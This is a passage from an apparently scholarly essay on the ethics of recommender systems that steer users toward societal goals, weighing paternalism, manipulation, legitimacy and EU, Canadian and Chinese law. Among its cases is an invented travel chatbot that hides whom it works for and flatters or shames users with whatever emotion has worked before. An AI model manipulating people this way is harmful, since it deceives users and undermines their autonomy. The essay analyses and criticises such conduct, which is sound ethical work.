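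A slider's starting position also matters. Participants who considered popularity, gender or nationality unimportant mostly left that slider near the middle. An operator that started it at 80 would in effect be choosing the goal for everyone who didn't care enough to move it, much as the Chinese delivery platform did when it made "no cutlery" the default. Those users could see and change the setting, which is better than a hidden weight, but many of them would not have made a choice.

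### The people who say no

The participants in these studies are a poor guide to how the public would answer. Many were students or in their early twenties, and some had volunteered to talk about fairness. In the Rotterdam experiment, 84 percent studied economics. A courier who uses a navigation app many times a day might be much less patient with a detour that helps other drivers.

Majority approval in a survey, even a perfectly representative one, may be a good reason to pursue a goal, but it isn't consent from the people who object. In the Amsterdam study, nine of the 101 respondents did not accept that other factors should affect how well the results matched their requirements. If the same share of a platform's ten million users felt that way, about 900,000 people would object. Some might object on principle and others for practical reasons, such as needing a flat near the station because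 they use a wheelchair.

Someone who approves of a system pursuing a societal goal hasn't agreed to it in every instance. A driver may be glad to take a longer route on most days but badly need the fastest one on the way to hospital. Asking drivers once, when they install the app, can't cover such trips, but a visible button for the fastest route could.

How far an operator can rely on volunteers depends on how many it needs. Google's traffic experiment diverted very few drivers, so an app might find enough volunteers by asking, as long as they drive on the crowded roads. But LinkedIn's re-ranker was meant to make the results representative in every search. If only sympathetic recruiters switched it on, women would gain visibility mainly with recruiters who were already looking for them.

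## When steering is paternalism and when it is manipulation

A driver who finds out that Google Maps chose a detour to help other people might call the app paternalistic, and another might feel manipulated. Paternalism is about why somebody interferes with a person and manipulation is about how, though people often confuse the two. An operator can often end manipulation by being open, but openness doesn't end paternalism. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is paternalistic even though everyone can read it.

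### For whose good?

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin analyses the concept in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002). One person, X, acts paternalistically towards another, Y, when:

1. what X does, or fails to do, interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy
2. Y has not consented
3. X acts only because X believes this will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good

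A helmet law meets all three conditions for a rider who would rather not wear a helmet. Google's traffic test fails the third, because Google diverted drivers to speed up other people's journeys. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider definition that also covers interfering with how a person decides, and that could more easily include a reordered list. But this definition still requires the interference to be for the person's own good, so it also excludes Google's detours.

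Diverting a driver for strangers' benefit is objectionable. A doctor who hides a diagnosis at least means to help the patient, but the operator who diverts the driver doesn't have that excuse. Kantians object that paternalism treats adults as mere means to their own good, and their objection is stronger when the good is someone else's.

It is also unclear whether the app interfered with the drivers' autonomy. Dworkin's clear cases of interference include threats, lies and withholding information that a person has a right to. Nobody threatened the drivers or stopped them from choosing another route, so the answer depends largely on whether they had a right to know why the app favoured the detour. That is a moral question, which we can't answer by defining paternalism.

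### "You'll be happier too"

Designers often add that the steering is also good for the user, and it can then become paternalistic if it overrides what the user wants. A travel app's tip about a little-known museum doesn't do this, because people open the app to find places they will enjoy.

Suppose Ines wants to see the Trevi Fountain, and the app ranks it low because the crowd will probably spoil her visit. If she wants a peaceful hour and has underestimated the crowd, the designer is correcting her choice of means. Dworkin uses *weak paternalism* for the view that such corrections are legitimate. If she knows about the crowd and wants to see the fountain anyway, the designer is replacing her aim with another, which only a *strong* paternalist would defend. Past clicks rarely show which is true, so a designer who expects her to be grateful later is mostly guessing.

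If a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, as in Mill's example, a *soft* paternalist would stop him only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and then let him decide. An app can do the same for Ines by telling her that the queue is long and leaving the fountain where she expects it.

Many proposals mix concern for the user with concern for others. Fabbri (2022), in *Social influence for societal interest*, imagines a shop that recommends a healthier product to someone who always buys unhealthy food, and mentions both the customer's own good and the cost of obesity to the public health system. Dworkin asks whether the word "only" in the third condition is too strict for such cases. One way to separate the motives is to imagine that obesity cost nobody else anything. If the shop would still recommend the healthier product, it is acting for the customer's own good, and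 a customer who wants crisps can fairly call that paternalistic.

Paternalism can also burden people it isn't meant to protect. Dworkin's example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers for the sake of smokers. He calls this *impure paternalism*. A delivery app that hides burger bars for the sake of diners' health would burden the bars' owners in much the same way.

Some designers hope to improve the user's character, an aim Dworkin calls *moral paternalism*. A feed that demotes hostile political posts could have this aim, or it could be meant only to protect the people the posts attack. The two aims diverge for a reader who still feels as much contempt for the other party as ever but votes peacefully, treats everyone politely and no longer shares insults. An operator who cared only about protecting other people would have little reason to intervene further. An operator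 who still wanted to soften the reader's private feelings would be trying to make the reader a better person, which most people never asked a social media company to do.

### Preventing harm to others

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to other people, never merely for the adult's own good. In his essay *Paternalism* (not the encyclopedia entry of the same title), Dworkin finds two kinds of argument behind this *harm principle*. One is utilitarian and supports only a presumption against interfering, because interference will sometimes do more good than harm. The other rests on the absolute value of free choice.

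Either way, the principle seems to favour steering users for the sake of others. An app that moves some drivers off a crowded road prevents harm to the rest. The case is difficult because each driver causes so little of that harm.

If 1,000 drivers all use Pigou's bridge, crossing takes 60 minutes, and each driver adds 3.6 seconds to everyone's crossing. Nobody would notice that delay, but across the other 999 drivers it adds up to almost an hour, about as long as one driver's entire trip. It would be a mistake to ignore this harm just because no victim could detect it.

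The size of the total also limits what anyone can ask of the driver. Once half of the drivers have moved to the country road, one more car on the bridge delays the others by about 30 minutes altogether and saves its own driver 30, so diverting more people would waste more time than it saves. The climate benefit of the greener route from Athlone to Limerick is worth about €1.10 on the assumptions used earlier, which justifies asking for much less. For the climate alone, the nine extra minutes are worth it only if the driver's time is worth less than about €7 an hour.

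Sometimes one person's restraint would make no difference. If a tourist had stayed off Barcelona's bus 116, another might well have taken the seat. Each tourist could truthfully say that the bus would have been full without them, yet together they kept people with walking sticks from getting on. The sensible reply is that the group causes the harm and each member shares in it. This gives the council a good reason to limit the number of tourists on the bus, but not to treat any of them as a culprit.

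The harm principle gives much less support to provider fairness. A shopper who never sees a new seller's bowls hasn't harmed the seller, just as someone who walks past a shop hasn't harmed its owner. A marketplace that promotes new sellers needs a different defence, such as its own duty to distribute attention fairly.

A stronger version of the argument is too broad. It holds that users have no right to burden others, so a diverted driver loses nothing they were entitled to. That would imply that customers have no right to join a queue, because each one makes it longer. Mill himself pointed out that people who win a competitive examination gain from others' disappointment without wronging them. The drivers were also using a public road that was open to them. Even when people have no right to do something, that is a reason to stop them openly, as a toll or a "residents only" sign does, but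 not by itself a reason to mislead them.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and from rational persuasion, but they don't agree on what it is. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains as influence people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits the usual complaint about recommender systems, since a list of recommendations looks the same whatever its purpose.

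But people can also manipulate each other openly. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, cites an example by the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". He does this openly, and she feels so guilty that she cancels.

Klenk adds that Susser and colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if it stays hidden. By that definition, a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride hasn't manipulated anyone if the customer sees through it, so whether he is a manipulator depends on how alert the customer is. The definition also encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. Ordinary speakers call an open guilt trip manipulation too, although a defender of the definition could classify it as pressure, a separate wrong.

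The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges with the economist Richard Thaler, argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) that an influence is manipulative to the degree that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's ability to reflect. He deliberately leaves what counts as sufficient to judgement. A deer-crossing sign is clearly acceptable, a subliminal advertisement clearly isn't, and a vivid sales pitch for a mortgage falls somewhere between.

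Sunstein writes that a justified feeling of betrayal afterwards often distinguishes manipulation. In *Manipulation*, he recounts, for example, how Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012 to see whether the emotional tone of other people's posts would affect their own. It did, and the published result caused widespread alarm.

In one of Sunstein's test cases, which is close to eco-routing, a city makes utilities supply clean energy by default, and customers can opt out to save money. By this definition, a utility that sent customers a letter with both prices and asked them to decide would be hard to fault, while one that mentioned the default only on page nine of the contract would give them little chance to reflect. Klenk objects that many harmless influences don't engage reflection either. The encyclopedia gives the example of dressing well for a job interview.

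In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) observes that people who would never rob or assault anyone still often manipulate their friends and family. He says they do this by trying to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. A belief is faulty if it is false, and an emotion is faulty if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also be faulty, when someone focuses on a detail that hardly matters to the choice. If a hotel app shows a large green leaf for a refillable soap dispenser, the leaf is accurate but might distract a guest from the flight, which causes most of the trip's emissions.

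Philosophers who think manipulation works by inducing mistakes disagree about whose standard determines what counts as a mistake. If it is the influencer's own, developers whose app calls a route greener because they wrongly believe it is aren't manipulating anybody. The approach also has trouble with nagging, which can wear people down without deceiving them. In his 2025 version, Noggle tries to cover nagging by treating giving in against one's better judgement as another kind of mistake.

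On Klenk's alternative account, manipulators are indifferent to whether their method helps people see their own reasons for acting. Suppose the makers of a meditation app send reminders to meditate. They aren't manipulating users if they chose reminders because these help users see why meditating is worthwhile, but they are if they would have sent the same reminders regardless, to keep people in the app. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that Klenk first called this indifference "carelessness" but dropped the word because it suggested someone lazy instead of a clever schemer.

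Manipulation is very common on Klenk's account. A parent who distracts a toddler with a song counts as a manipulator, and so do many sellers. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is necessarily wrong.

### One message, different answers

Suppose a tourist looks up a bus to a hilltop park and reads: "We'd like visitors to walk. Carme, who is 81, couldn't get on this morning because the bus was full." The story is true, and the next bus will be full as well. But the operator tested fifty messages and chose this one because it put off the most tourists. It would have shown an unrelated sad photo if that had worked better.

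This isn't manipulation under the hidden-influence account, because the message states its purpose. It probably isn't under Noggle's account either, since the tourist's belief is true and a little guilt about taking a scarce seat seems appropriate. The answer is less certain under Sunstein's definition, because the message offers something to think about but might also make the tourist feel too guilty to think. Klenk would call it manipulation, since the operator didn't care whether the message gave anyone a reason to walk.

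The tourist would have reason for concern even though this message is true and relevant, because next week the same testing could just as easily select a false and irrelevant one.

An algorithm can test many designs and keep whichever changes behaviour most. The designs it keeps can include some that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them, even though there may be no one who intends to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses. One could drop the requirement of intent, say that such systems manipulate only in a looser sense, or hold the designers responsible for not taking enough care. The last is the most useful for recommender systems, because it gives them a reason to check what the software has learned.

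No account of manipulation is generally accepted, and Barnhill suggests that applied ethicists can often do without one. They can identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether that feature is objectionable. In Carme's case, they can ask whether the indiscriminate testing is objectionable without first defining manipulation.

Even a clear case of manipulation may be justified. In the encyclopedia's example, an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Most people would approve, but on one common view the interrogator should still have used an honest method if one was available. Showing that the target lost nothing isn't enough to defend manipulation, because few philosophers, if any, think it is wrong only when it harms its target.

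A failed attempt to manipulate someone can still wrong them. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) helps explain why by separating autonomy as a capacity from autonomy as a right. A misleading website may violate people's right to be treated as capable of deciding for themselves, even if experienced users see through it and decide well.

### Somebody has to choose the order

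Operators can answer that no ranking is neutral, and that since some hotel must come first, it may as well be one that helps the neighbourhood. Defenders of nudges say much the same about cafeterias, where some dish has to be at eye level.

The encyclopedia's reply is an example in which Jones, on a packed underground train to a job interview, can't avoid bumping into people. He uses this as cover to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse bumping the rival on purpose. Hansen and Jespersen likewise argue in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that policymakers take on responsibilities when they intentionally intervene in people's lives.

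The reply doesn't justify the old ranking, though. Platforms also deliberately order options to win clicks and commissions, so the neighbour isn't asking them to start interfering with an untouched list. The neutrality argument shows that leaving a ranking alone needs a defence too, but not that a particular replacement is acceptable or that the operator may keep quiet about it.

Users can reasonably demand that a service rank options the way it says it does. If someone asks a friend for the quickest way to the station and the friend names a slower street to spare a neighbour the noise, the friend has misled them, even though the street leads to the station. A service that offers the "best route" or hotels "picked for you" makes a similar implied promise. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, and those terms vary. Visitors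 expect a navigation app to serve their interests, but not a city's tourist office, which they expect to serve the city.

Most people in the Amsterdam survey wanted a recommender to put their needs first and to tell them when it considered other people's. This weakens the objection companies might make, that everyone knows they have interests of their own. A traveller can also suspect that companies are selfish without knowing that this particular list favours hotels outside the centre.

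An operator that promises users the best route can still pursue societal goals. If two routes both take 30 minutes, its app can pick the one that helps other drivers and still honestly call it the best. If the chosen route takes 35 minutes, it can't. The promise therefore limits the trade-off weight. An operator that wants a higher weight can change the description to one that is still accurate, such as "Suggested route: eases traffic, 5 minutes longer."

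### An exit that nobody looks for

Another common defence is that users remain free to choose. They can scroll down, tap another route or board a bus that the app doesn't list. This freedom distinguishes steering from coercion, and it protects people who already know what they want. A tourist determined to see the Trevi Fountain will find it wherever it appears in the list.

People use recommender systems mainly when they don't know what they want or what is available. The ability to opt out helps them only if they can tell that the system is steering them. A driver who thinks the detour is the ordinary route has no reason to look for another. Hansen and Jespersen go further and argue that nudging doesn't inherently preserve liberty.

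The philosopher John Rawls's *publicity principle* can be used to test hidden goals. As Thaler and Sunstein use it, the principle rules out policies that their makers couldn't or wouldn't defend in public. If a company would be embarrassed to explain its ranking, something is probably wrong with the ranking.

Secrecy isn't always a sign of a bad goal, however. The researchers who reordered feeds on X kept the details from participants because knowing them could have distorted the answers. If an app announced that it had hidden the 116 bus, tourists would look for it. That would defeat the measure, but it wouldn't show that relieving crowding on the bus was wrong. Under the principle, operators must be able to defend the practice in general, but they don't have to announce it at the moment of choice.

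A fair test would put the explanation to the people being steered, because a practice can be popular with those who benefit and still seem outrageous to those it disadvantages. Barcelona's council eventually defended the missing bus at a press conference, and residents, who gained from it, were delighted. The tourists whom the council was steering never heard the argument.

Hansen and Jespersen argue that passing the publicity test isn't enough either. A chatbot that shames tourists out of flying would still be shaming them even if a majority approved. The test is good at exposing goals that depend on nobody finding out. Disclosure hasn't weakened defaults on average, so operators who say that openness would make their steering fail should have to show it.

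### Asking first

Fabbri proposes that recommenders ask people about societal goals instead of quietly pursuing them. The idea comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who argued in 2016 that mild paternalism can be compatible with tolerance if the designer changes only the information people get, not their options. The designer makes users stop and choose without deciding for them.

A social media platform might ask users whether they want public-interest content alongside their ordinary recommendations. Fabbri thinks asking works best in conversation, because a chatbot can do it before it recommends anything. In his main example, Alice tells a news chatbot that she is interested in a category of articles with a lot of misinformation. The chatbot tells her about the misinformation and asks whether she really wants to see the articles. An ordinary recommender could warn her only after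 she had read a few.

Fabbri also argues that companies would gain from asking users, because users' answers reveal what they like more precisely than clicks do. But companies could also use those answers to persuade users more effectively later.

The proposal deals well with the problem of the unseen exit, since people can't overlook a question they have to answer. But the wording and frequency of the question matter. "Do you really want to see this?" hints at the right answer, and a chatbot that asks it every morning is nagging, which the encyclopedia lists among manipulative tactics. A better system would say what the user would give up and who would benefit, accept either answer, and not ask again until the user's circumstances change. A navigation app could ask, for example, "May we add up to three minutes to your trips when it clears traffic for others?" This also improves on Alice's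 case, because a driver who says yes has consented to a goal that really is for other people, and nobody has to judge what is good for the driver.

### Five cases

The table applies Dworkin's definition of paternalism and the four accounts of manipulation. In the travel chatbot case, which is invented, a crowded city pays a travel site to send visitors elsewhere, so the site's assistant tells every user that a quiet town is "a perfect match for you". It has also learned from past chats which users to flatter and which to make feel guilty.

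| Case | Paternalism (Dworkin) | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic experiment | No | Yes, if drivers weren't told | To some degree | Possibly | Yes |
| Eco-routing | Only if meant solely for the driver's good | No | Slightly | No | Probably not |
| Missing bus | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
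| Gender-representative search | No | Partly | No | No | Probably not |
| Travel chatbot | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Google wouldn't say whether it had told drivers about the traffic experiment. If it hadn't, they had no chance to weigh the reason for the detour. Either way, the method would have worked just as well on drivers who had no reason to take the detour. The result is less certain on Noggle's account because Google may not have been trying to mislead anyone. If the app showed accurate times for each route, drivers' only likely false belief was that the top route was listed first for their benefit. The low stakes also make this a mild case. A short note with the extra time and a button for the usual route would reverse the verdict on all four accounts.

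Eco-routing is less manipulative than the traffic experiment because drivers can see the leaf, compare the routes when the difference is large, and switch the preference off. Those features give them reasons for choosing a route, namely fuel and time. Many drivers never think about the default, so there is still a small doubt about whether it is manipulative on Sunstein's account. If Google removed the leaf and the comparison but kept the default, eco-routing would become much like the traffic experiment. It would become paternalistic if Google overrode drivers' requests for the fastest route solely because it thought they should save money.

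Leaving the bus out of the apps was manipulation by every account. Someone who searched for a way to Park Güell was likely to conclude that there was no such bus, and the council gained from that mistake. It wasn't paternalism, because the purpose was to help residents rather than the tourists it misled. The council's best defence is that the manipulation was justified, since residents had struggled to board for years and tourists had other ways to get there. That defence is weaker because the council had an honest alternative. It could have asked the apps to show the larger buses first and to list this one with a warning that it was small, usually full and needed by residents. Tourists would then have known what they were choosing. If the warning had failed, a rule giving residents priority would have been more restrictive but still honest.

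LinkedIn's gender-representative search wasn't paternalistic, because it wasn't done solely for the good of the recruiters it steered. It probably wasn't manipulative either, although its influence was partly hidden. LinkedIn described the method publicly, but recruiters couldn't see its effect on the list in front of them. They still read the profiles and made up their own minds. If the old scores underrated women, the new order may have given recruiters a more accurate picture, and a good candidate's profile is a reason to write to her. The search would have been manipulative if LinkedIn had shown a "match score" and secretly raised it for women, because recruiters would then have relied on a false number. LinkedIn could remove the remaining doubt about its actual search by stating above the results that they reflect the gender mix of qualified candidates.

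The travel chatbot is manipulative because it conceals whom it is working for, misleads people about how well the town suits them and uses whatever emotion has worked before. It isn't paternalistic, because the city is paying for its own relief rather than the travellers' benefit. If the site claimed that travellers would become more responsible people, it would also be morally paternalistic.

Disclosure alone would fix only part of this. If the chatbot began by saying that the city had paid for it to recommend quieter places, its purpose would no longer be hidden. But it could still flatter and shame people, and it would still be manipulative by Klenk's account and probably by Noggle's. To stop being manipulative by those accounts too, the site would have to stop selecting appeals by how well they work and have the assistant compare the towns honestly. The assistant might say that the quiet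 town has cheaper rooms and no queues, that the last train back leaves at eight, and that someone who has come to see the cathedral should go to the city.

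## Who may set the goals

Drivers who see a route labelled "eases traffic, 5 minutes longer" know how it differs from the faster one, but someone else decided that easing traffic was worth five extra minutes. A driver could believe the label and still ask why that person's judgement should count for everyone. People will go on disagreeing about such goals, so whoever sets them needs *legitimacy*, a standing that others have reason to accept even when they would have decided differently.

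### What adding up cannot settle

Perhaps nobody needs special standing to set the goals, because the right goal can be calculated. An operator could estimate what each option does for everyone it affects, add up the gains and losses, and pick the option with the largest total. Milano and colleagues found that researchers design multistakeholder recommenders in roughly this way. The methods come from neoclassical welfare economics, which equates people's welfare with the satisfaction of their preferences and infers those preferences from their choices.

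Suppose an app could steer 1,000 tourists from an old town to a suburb. Each tourist would lose 0.1, each of 200 people in the old town would gain 0.4, and each of 100 people in the suburb would lose 0.3.

| Who counts | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tourists and the old town | −20 | Don't steer |
| The old town and the suburb | +50 | Steer |
| All three groups | −50 | Don't steer |
| All three groups, with the old town counted double | +30 | Steer |

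The arithmetic is correct in every row, but it can't determine whether a city should count its visitors, or whether a night's sleep matters more than a view. Adding gains and losses also requires a common scale. If the tourists' loss comes from clicks and the residents' gain from a survey about noise, we can't tell whether 0.4 on one scale is four times as much as 0.1 on the other. Counting people is difficult too. A resident who uses the app belongs to two groups and might be counted twice, while a family that shares one account might be counted as a single person.

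Spotify's payments to artists show how an accounting rule can determine whose interests count. According to Milano and colleagues, the company pools subscribers' money and divides it among artists in proportion to their streams. Suppose Ann and Bob each pay €10. Ann plays a local band 10 times, and Bob plays famous artists 90 times. Leaving out Spotify's own share, the band gets a tenth of the pool, or €2, although Ann listened to nobody else. If Spotify divided each subscriber's payment separately, the band would get Ann's full €10. The choice between these formulas depends on whether subscribers or streams should count equally.

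Preferences are also an unreliable basis, because a recommender can change them. A system could score well by teaching people to like whatever was cheapest to supply and then supplying it. Adding up utilities leaves out rights as well. A leak of private data wrongs people even if they never notice it. Milano and colleagues still set rights aside in their analysis, because designers find consequences easier to build into software.

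They still defend the multistakeholder approach. Most of these difficulties also affect systems that serve only users, and an operator that leaves other people out of the formula often favours some of them anyway, through adjustments that nobody explains. That is a good reason to write the weights down where people can challenge them, but it doesn't settle who should choose the weights.

### Serving the operator or serving society

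Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two standards that people often confuse when they say an AI system should do what "we" want. *Direct alignment* means pursuing the goals of the system's operator, while *social alignment* means pursuing the goals of society, taking into account everyone the system affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommender to maximise engagement, learns that it is increasing political polarisation, and continues anyway. The system does what its operator wants but harms other people.

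A recommender's operator is usually the company, not the user. A hotel ranking could therefore be perfectly aligned with its operator while serving neither travellers nor the hotels' neighbours.

Ideal social alignment would require society to rank every outcome, which it usually can't do. Suppose three equally large groups of residents disagree about where a city should send its visitors. One prefers the harbour to the hill and the hill to the market. Another prefers the hill, then the market, then the harbour, and the third prefers the market, then the harbour, then the hill. Two thirds of residents prefer the harbour to the hill, two thirds prefer the hill to the market, and two thirds prefer the market to the harbour, so whichever place the city picks, a majority would prefer another.

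The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no voting method that meets a few modest conditions can always turn people's rankings into a consistent collective ranking, unless it lets one person dictate the result.

Korinek and Balwit therefore propose a more limited standard. People agree about some comparisons even when they can't rank everything, and a system is socially aligned if it never contradicts that agreement. Nearly everybody would reject a navigation app that blocked ambulances to save commuters a minute. But people are unlikely to agree whether a detour of three minutes or six is fair, and whoever sets a trade-off weight has to decide that sort of question. Smaller groups tend to agree on more, which is one argument for settling such questions locally.

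Good intentions are no substitute for a democratic process. Korinek and Balwit point out that a perfect altruist who runs a system for society's benefit becomes a dictator as soon as the altruist is wrong about what society wants. Without a democratic process, nobody can correct the mistake.

### When a ranking governs people

In *Lecture I*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) treats this as a problem about power. He argues that platforms, search engines and chat assistants shape how people deal with one another, and that they govern when they set and enforce the norms of those dealings. Anyone who governs must justify what they use the power for, how they use it, and why they should be the ones to hold it.

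A good result doesn't by itself justify the power used to achieve it. Suppose a company ranks hotels in a way that helps the people who live near them. The company still has unaccountable power over those residents if nobody outside it can find out how the ranking works, contest it or stop the company from changing it next month. Lazar thinks a grave emergency can sometimes excuse such power, but a net benefit in ordinary times can't.

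Lazar argues that the authority to govern has to come from the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures. He applies this to Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts. The board often reaches reasonable decisions by careful procedures, but in his view it lacks the authority to govern because it has its power only through Facebook's decision, made on its own, to create it.

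Most theories of political authority are about why people should obey commands. Software often works without commands, by making some options hard or impossible to choose. Lazar imagines a virtual city, Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers have made every forbidden act impossible. The residents don't obey the law, because they can't break it, but they could still ask who gave the designers the right to decide what to forbid. A map that leaves out a bus line raises the same issue on a small scale.

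He derives five standards for power of this kind from the values behind ordinary legal procedure. People should have a say in the rules and be able to see how they work. Those in charge should apply the rules consistently and answer for misconduct. If all that fails, people should have reasonable opportunities to resist.

This may seem too much to require of a site that ranks hotels, since a bookseller doesn't need a vote to decide which novels go in the window. Lazar accepts that when people act within a domain that is properly theirs, the questions of how and by whom are easy to answer. The disagreement is therefore about which rankings fall within their operator's own domain. A small craft site's ranking probably does, since a potter who dislikes it can sell elsewhere, but the routes chosen by a navigation app that half a city uses do not, because they send cars past the homes of people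 who never installed it.

### The company and its engineers

The company that runs a recommender has some advantages in setting its goals. It pays for the system, understands its data, and can correct a bad ranking within hours. Users who dislike the goal can go to a competitor. When two routes take equally long, it would be excessive to require a referendum before a navigation app can direct drivers away from a crowded road.

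The more users give up for a goal, the less standing the company has to set it. Users can leave only after they notice the goal, and neighbours affected by the recommendations can't opt out at all. The company also profits from the ranking, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a goal is sincere or just convenient. For example, a hotel site might say it is promoting quiet districts out of concern for them in the same year that those districts pay it higher commissions. A global company that decides how much tourism is too much would also be applying its view to cities whose residents disagree.

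Engineers have a different claim to set the goals, because they know what the numbers mean and may be the first to see that a model is harming someone. If they never raised the interests of outsiders, a company might not consider those interests. But employers pick engineers for technical skill, which doesn't make anyone a better judge of how much a resident's peace is worth. Engineers are also especially likely to become Korinek and Balwit's well-meaning dictators, because they can put what they think society wants directly into the code.

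Burke and colleagues cite research in which practitioners reported little leeway to consult stakeholders widely, even when they thought it would be valuable. *Recommending With, Not For*, a 2025 paper by Michael Ekstrand and others, argues for designing recommenders with the people they affect. In the usual process it describes, designers think of an improvement, test it on old data, perhaps show it to a few users, and then run a live test. The live test gives users some say because it counts what they do, but they can only respond to versions the team has already chosen. It gives no say to people who are affected but don't use the system, such as neighbours.

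Ekstrand and colleagues want designers to be more than "stenographers" who write down what others want. Engineers are needed to explain, for example, that a guaranteed minimum for every host would burden some travellers much more than others. But engineers shouldn't have the final say on whether that burden is acceptable.

### Governments and what the law requires

An elected government answers to people who don't use the app as well as those who do. It can impose the same rules on all competitors, so no company loses customers by being the only one to send drivers on detours. It can also compensate people who lose out. Lazar adds that people who have authorised a government through democratic procedures have a weaker complaint when it makes an honest mistake. But majorities can neglect minorities, users in other countries have no vote, and a government that controls rankings can use them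 to protect itself.

The European Union has mostly regulated how platforms rank things and left the choice of goals to them. Under Article 27 of its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, online platforms other than small ones must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria, give reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have to change them. If a hotel site gives substantial weight to relieving crowded districts, it should say so there. But it doesn't have to publish λ or mark the hotels it has moved in the ranking, and few travellers read the terms before booking.

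Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling (Article 38). This protects people's data, but the option can still serve a societal goal. For example, a site could sort hotels by price and average rating, give those in quiet districts the same hidden bonus on everyone's list, and call that its non-profiling option.

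The Act also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, civic discourse and public health, but not crowded squares or traffic jams. Article 35 lists changes to recommender systems among the possible measures. This gives a platform some public backing for demoting, say, dangerous medical advice, although the platform still chooses the method.

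Sellers have had similar protection since July 2020 under the EU's platform-to-business regulation. Marketplaces and booking sites must tell business users the main parameters that determine ranking, why some count more than others, and whether paying can improve a position. They don't have to reveal the algorithm, but a host whose bookings collapse can at least learn that location now counts for more. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a package to simplify digital law.

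The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation, but the threshold is high. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three further conditions hold:

- the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- it leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made
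- it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others

The invented travel chatbot flatters tourists into visiting a quiet town because a city has paid for it. This counted as manipulation under every account, but the ban probably wouldn't cover it, because the ban requires significant harm and a disappointing weekend hardly qualifies. Ordinary consumer law against misleading practices might cover it. The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address problems such as deceptive interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It consulted the public from July to October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would have to approve any proposal before it became law.

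### Two national mandates

Canada and China have gone further than disclosure and told platforms what to promote. Canada's Parliament set the goal in the Online Streaming Act of 2023, which amended broadcasting law to say that online services shall "clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming" in English, French and Indigenous languages. The broadcasting regulator can set conditions to make such programmes easier to find, but it may not require a particular algorithm or source code, so each company decides how to change its ranking.

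China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect in March 2022, require services to uphold "mainstream values", spread "positive energy", and display content that fits those values prominently, such as on home pages and trending lists. Services must also tell users the basic principles and purposes of their algorithms and let them switch off personalised recommendations. Delivery platforms must protect couriers' rights when using algorithms to assign orders and set working hours.

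A government mandate can't be enough to make a goal legitimate, because both would then qualify. Both are public and pursue an aim that individual viewers never asked for. China's rules even include transparency and an opt-out, so those features alone can't distinguish a legitimate goal from an illegitimate one.

The Canadian and Chinese rules differ in whether people can reject the goal. Canadians who find the policy patronising can say so on the services it regulates, challenge the regulator in court, and vote for a party that would repeal the law. The Chinese rules cover what people read about the government, so they weaken the criticism that might lead to their repeal. A defender could answer that the rules also reduce harmful content and that many citizens approve of them. Many may well approve, but it is hard to know how much weight to give their approval when the government influences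 the news they base it on.

Canada's law doesn't pass every test either. A Mexican singer who drops down a Canadian playlist because of the law had no vote on it. This seems tolerable, because the loss is small and most countries support their own culture in some way. It would seem much less tolerable if a large country told a global platform to hide foreign news. A democratic mandate is thus a strong reason to accept a goal if its downsides fall mainly on the voters, but a weaker one if they fall on outsiders.

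### City officials

A city council often understands a local problem better than a ministry or a company does. It knows, for example, which staircase is blocked at noon and which bus a clinic's patients take. Residents can vote the council out, and the council can add buses or close a street as well as ask an app for help.

Tourists and commuters can't vote in city elections, and neither can residents of the next town, which may receive the diverted crowds. A city council is therefore always tempted to solve its problems in ways that disadvantage people who can't vote it out. Barcelona's elected council had a good reason to want tourists off the 116 bus, but it still left them to plan their trips with a map that omitted the route.

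A council has a strong claim to decide who may use its streets and buses, but a much weaker claim to decide what visitors may know about them. It could strengthen the second claim by publishing each request it makes to a platform, with a reason and an end date, and by consulting the districts where visitors are likely to go instead. A traveller who relied on a bus the platform left out would then have somewhere to complain.

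### Letting people's models vote

The people a system affects know things that officials and companies don't, and they have to live with the result. But a ranking system makes thousands of decisions a day, too many for people to vote on each one. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to solve this by having computer models vote on people's behalf.

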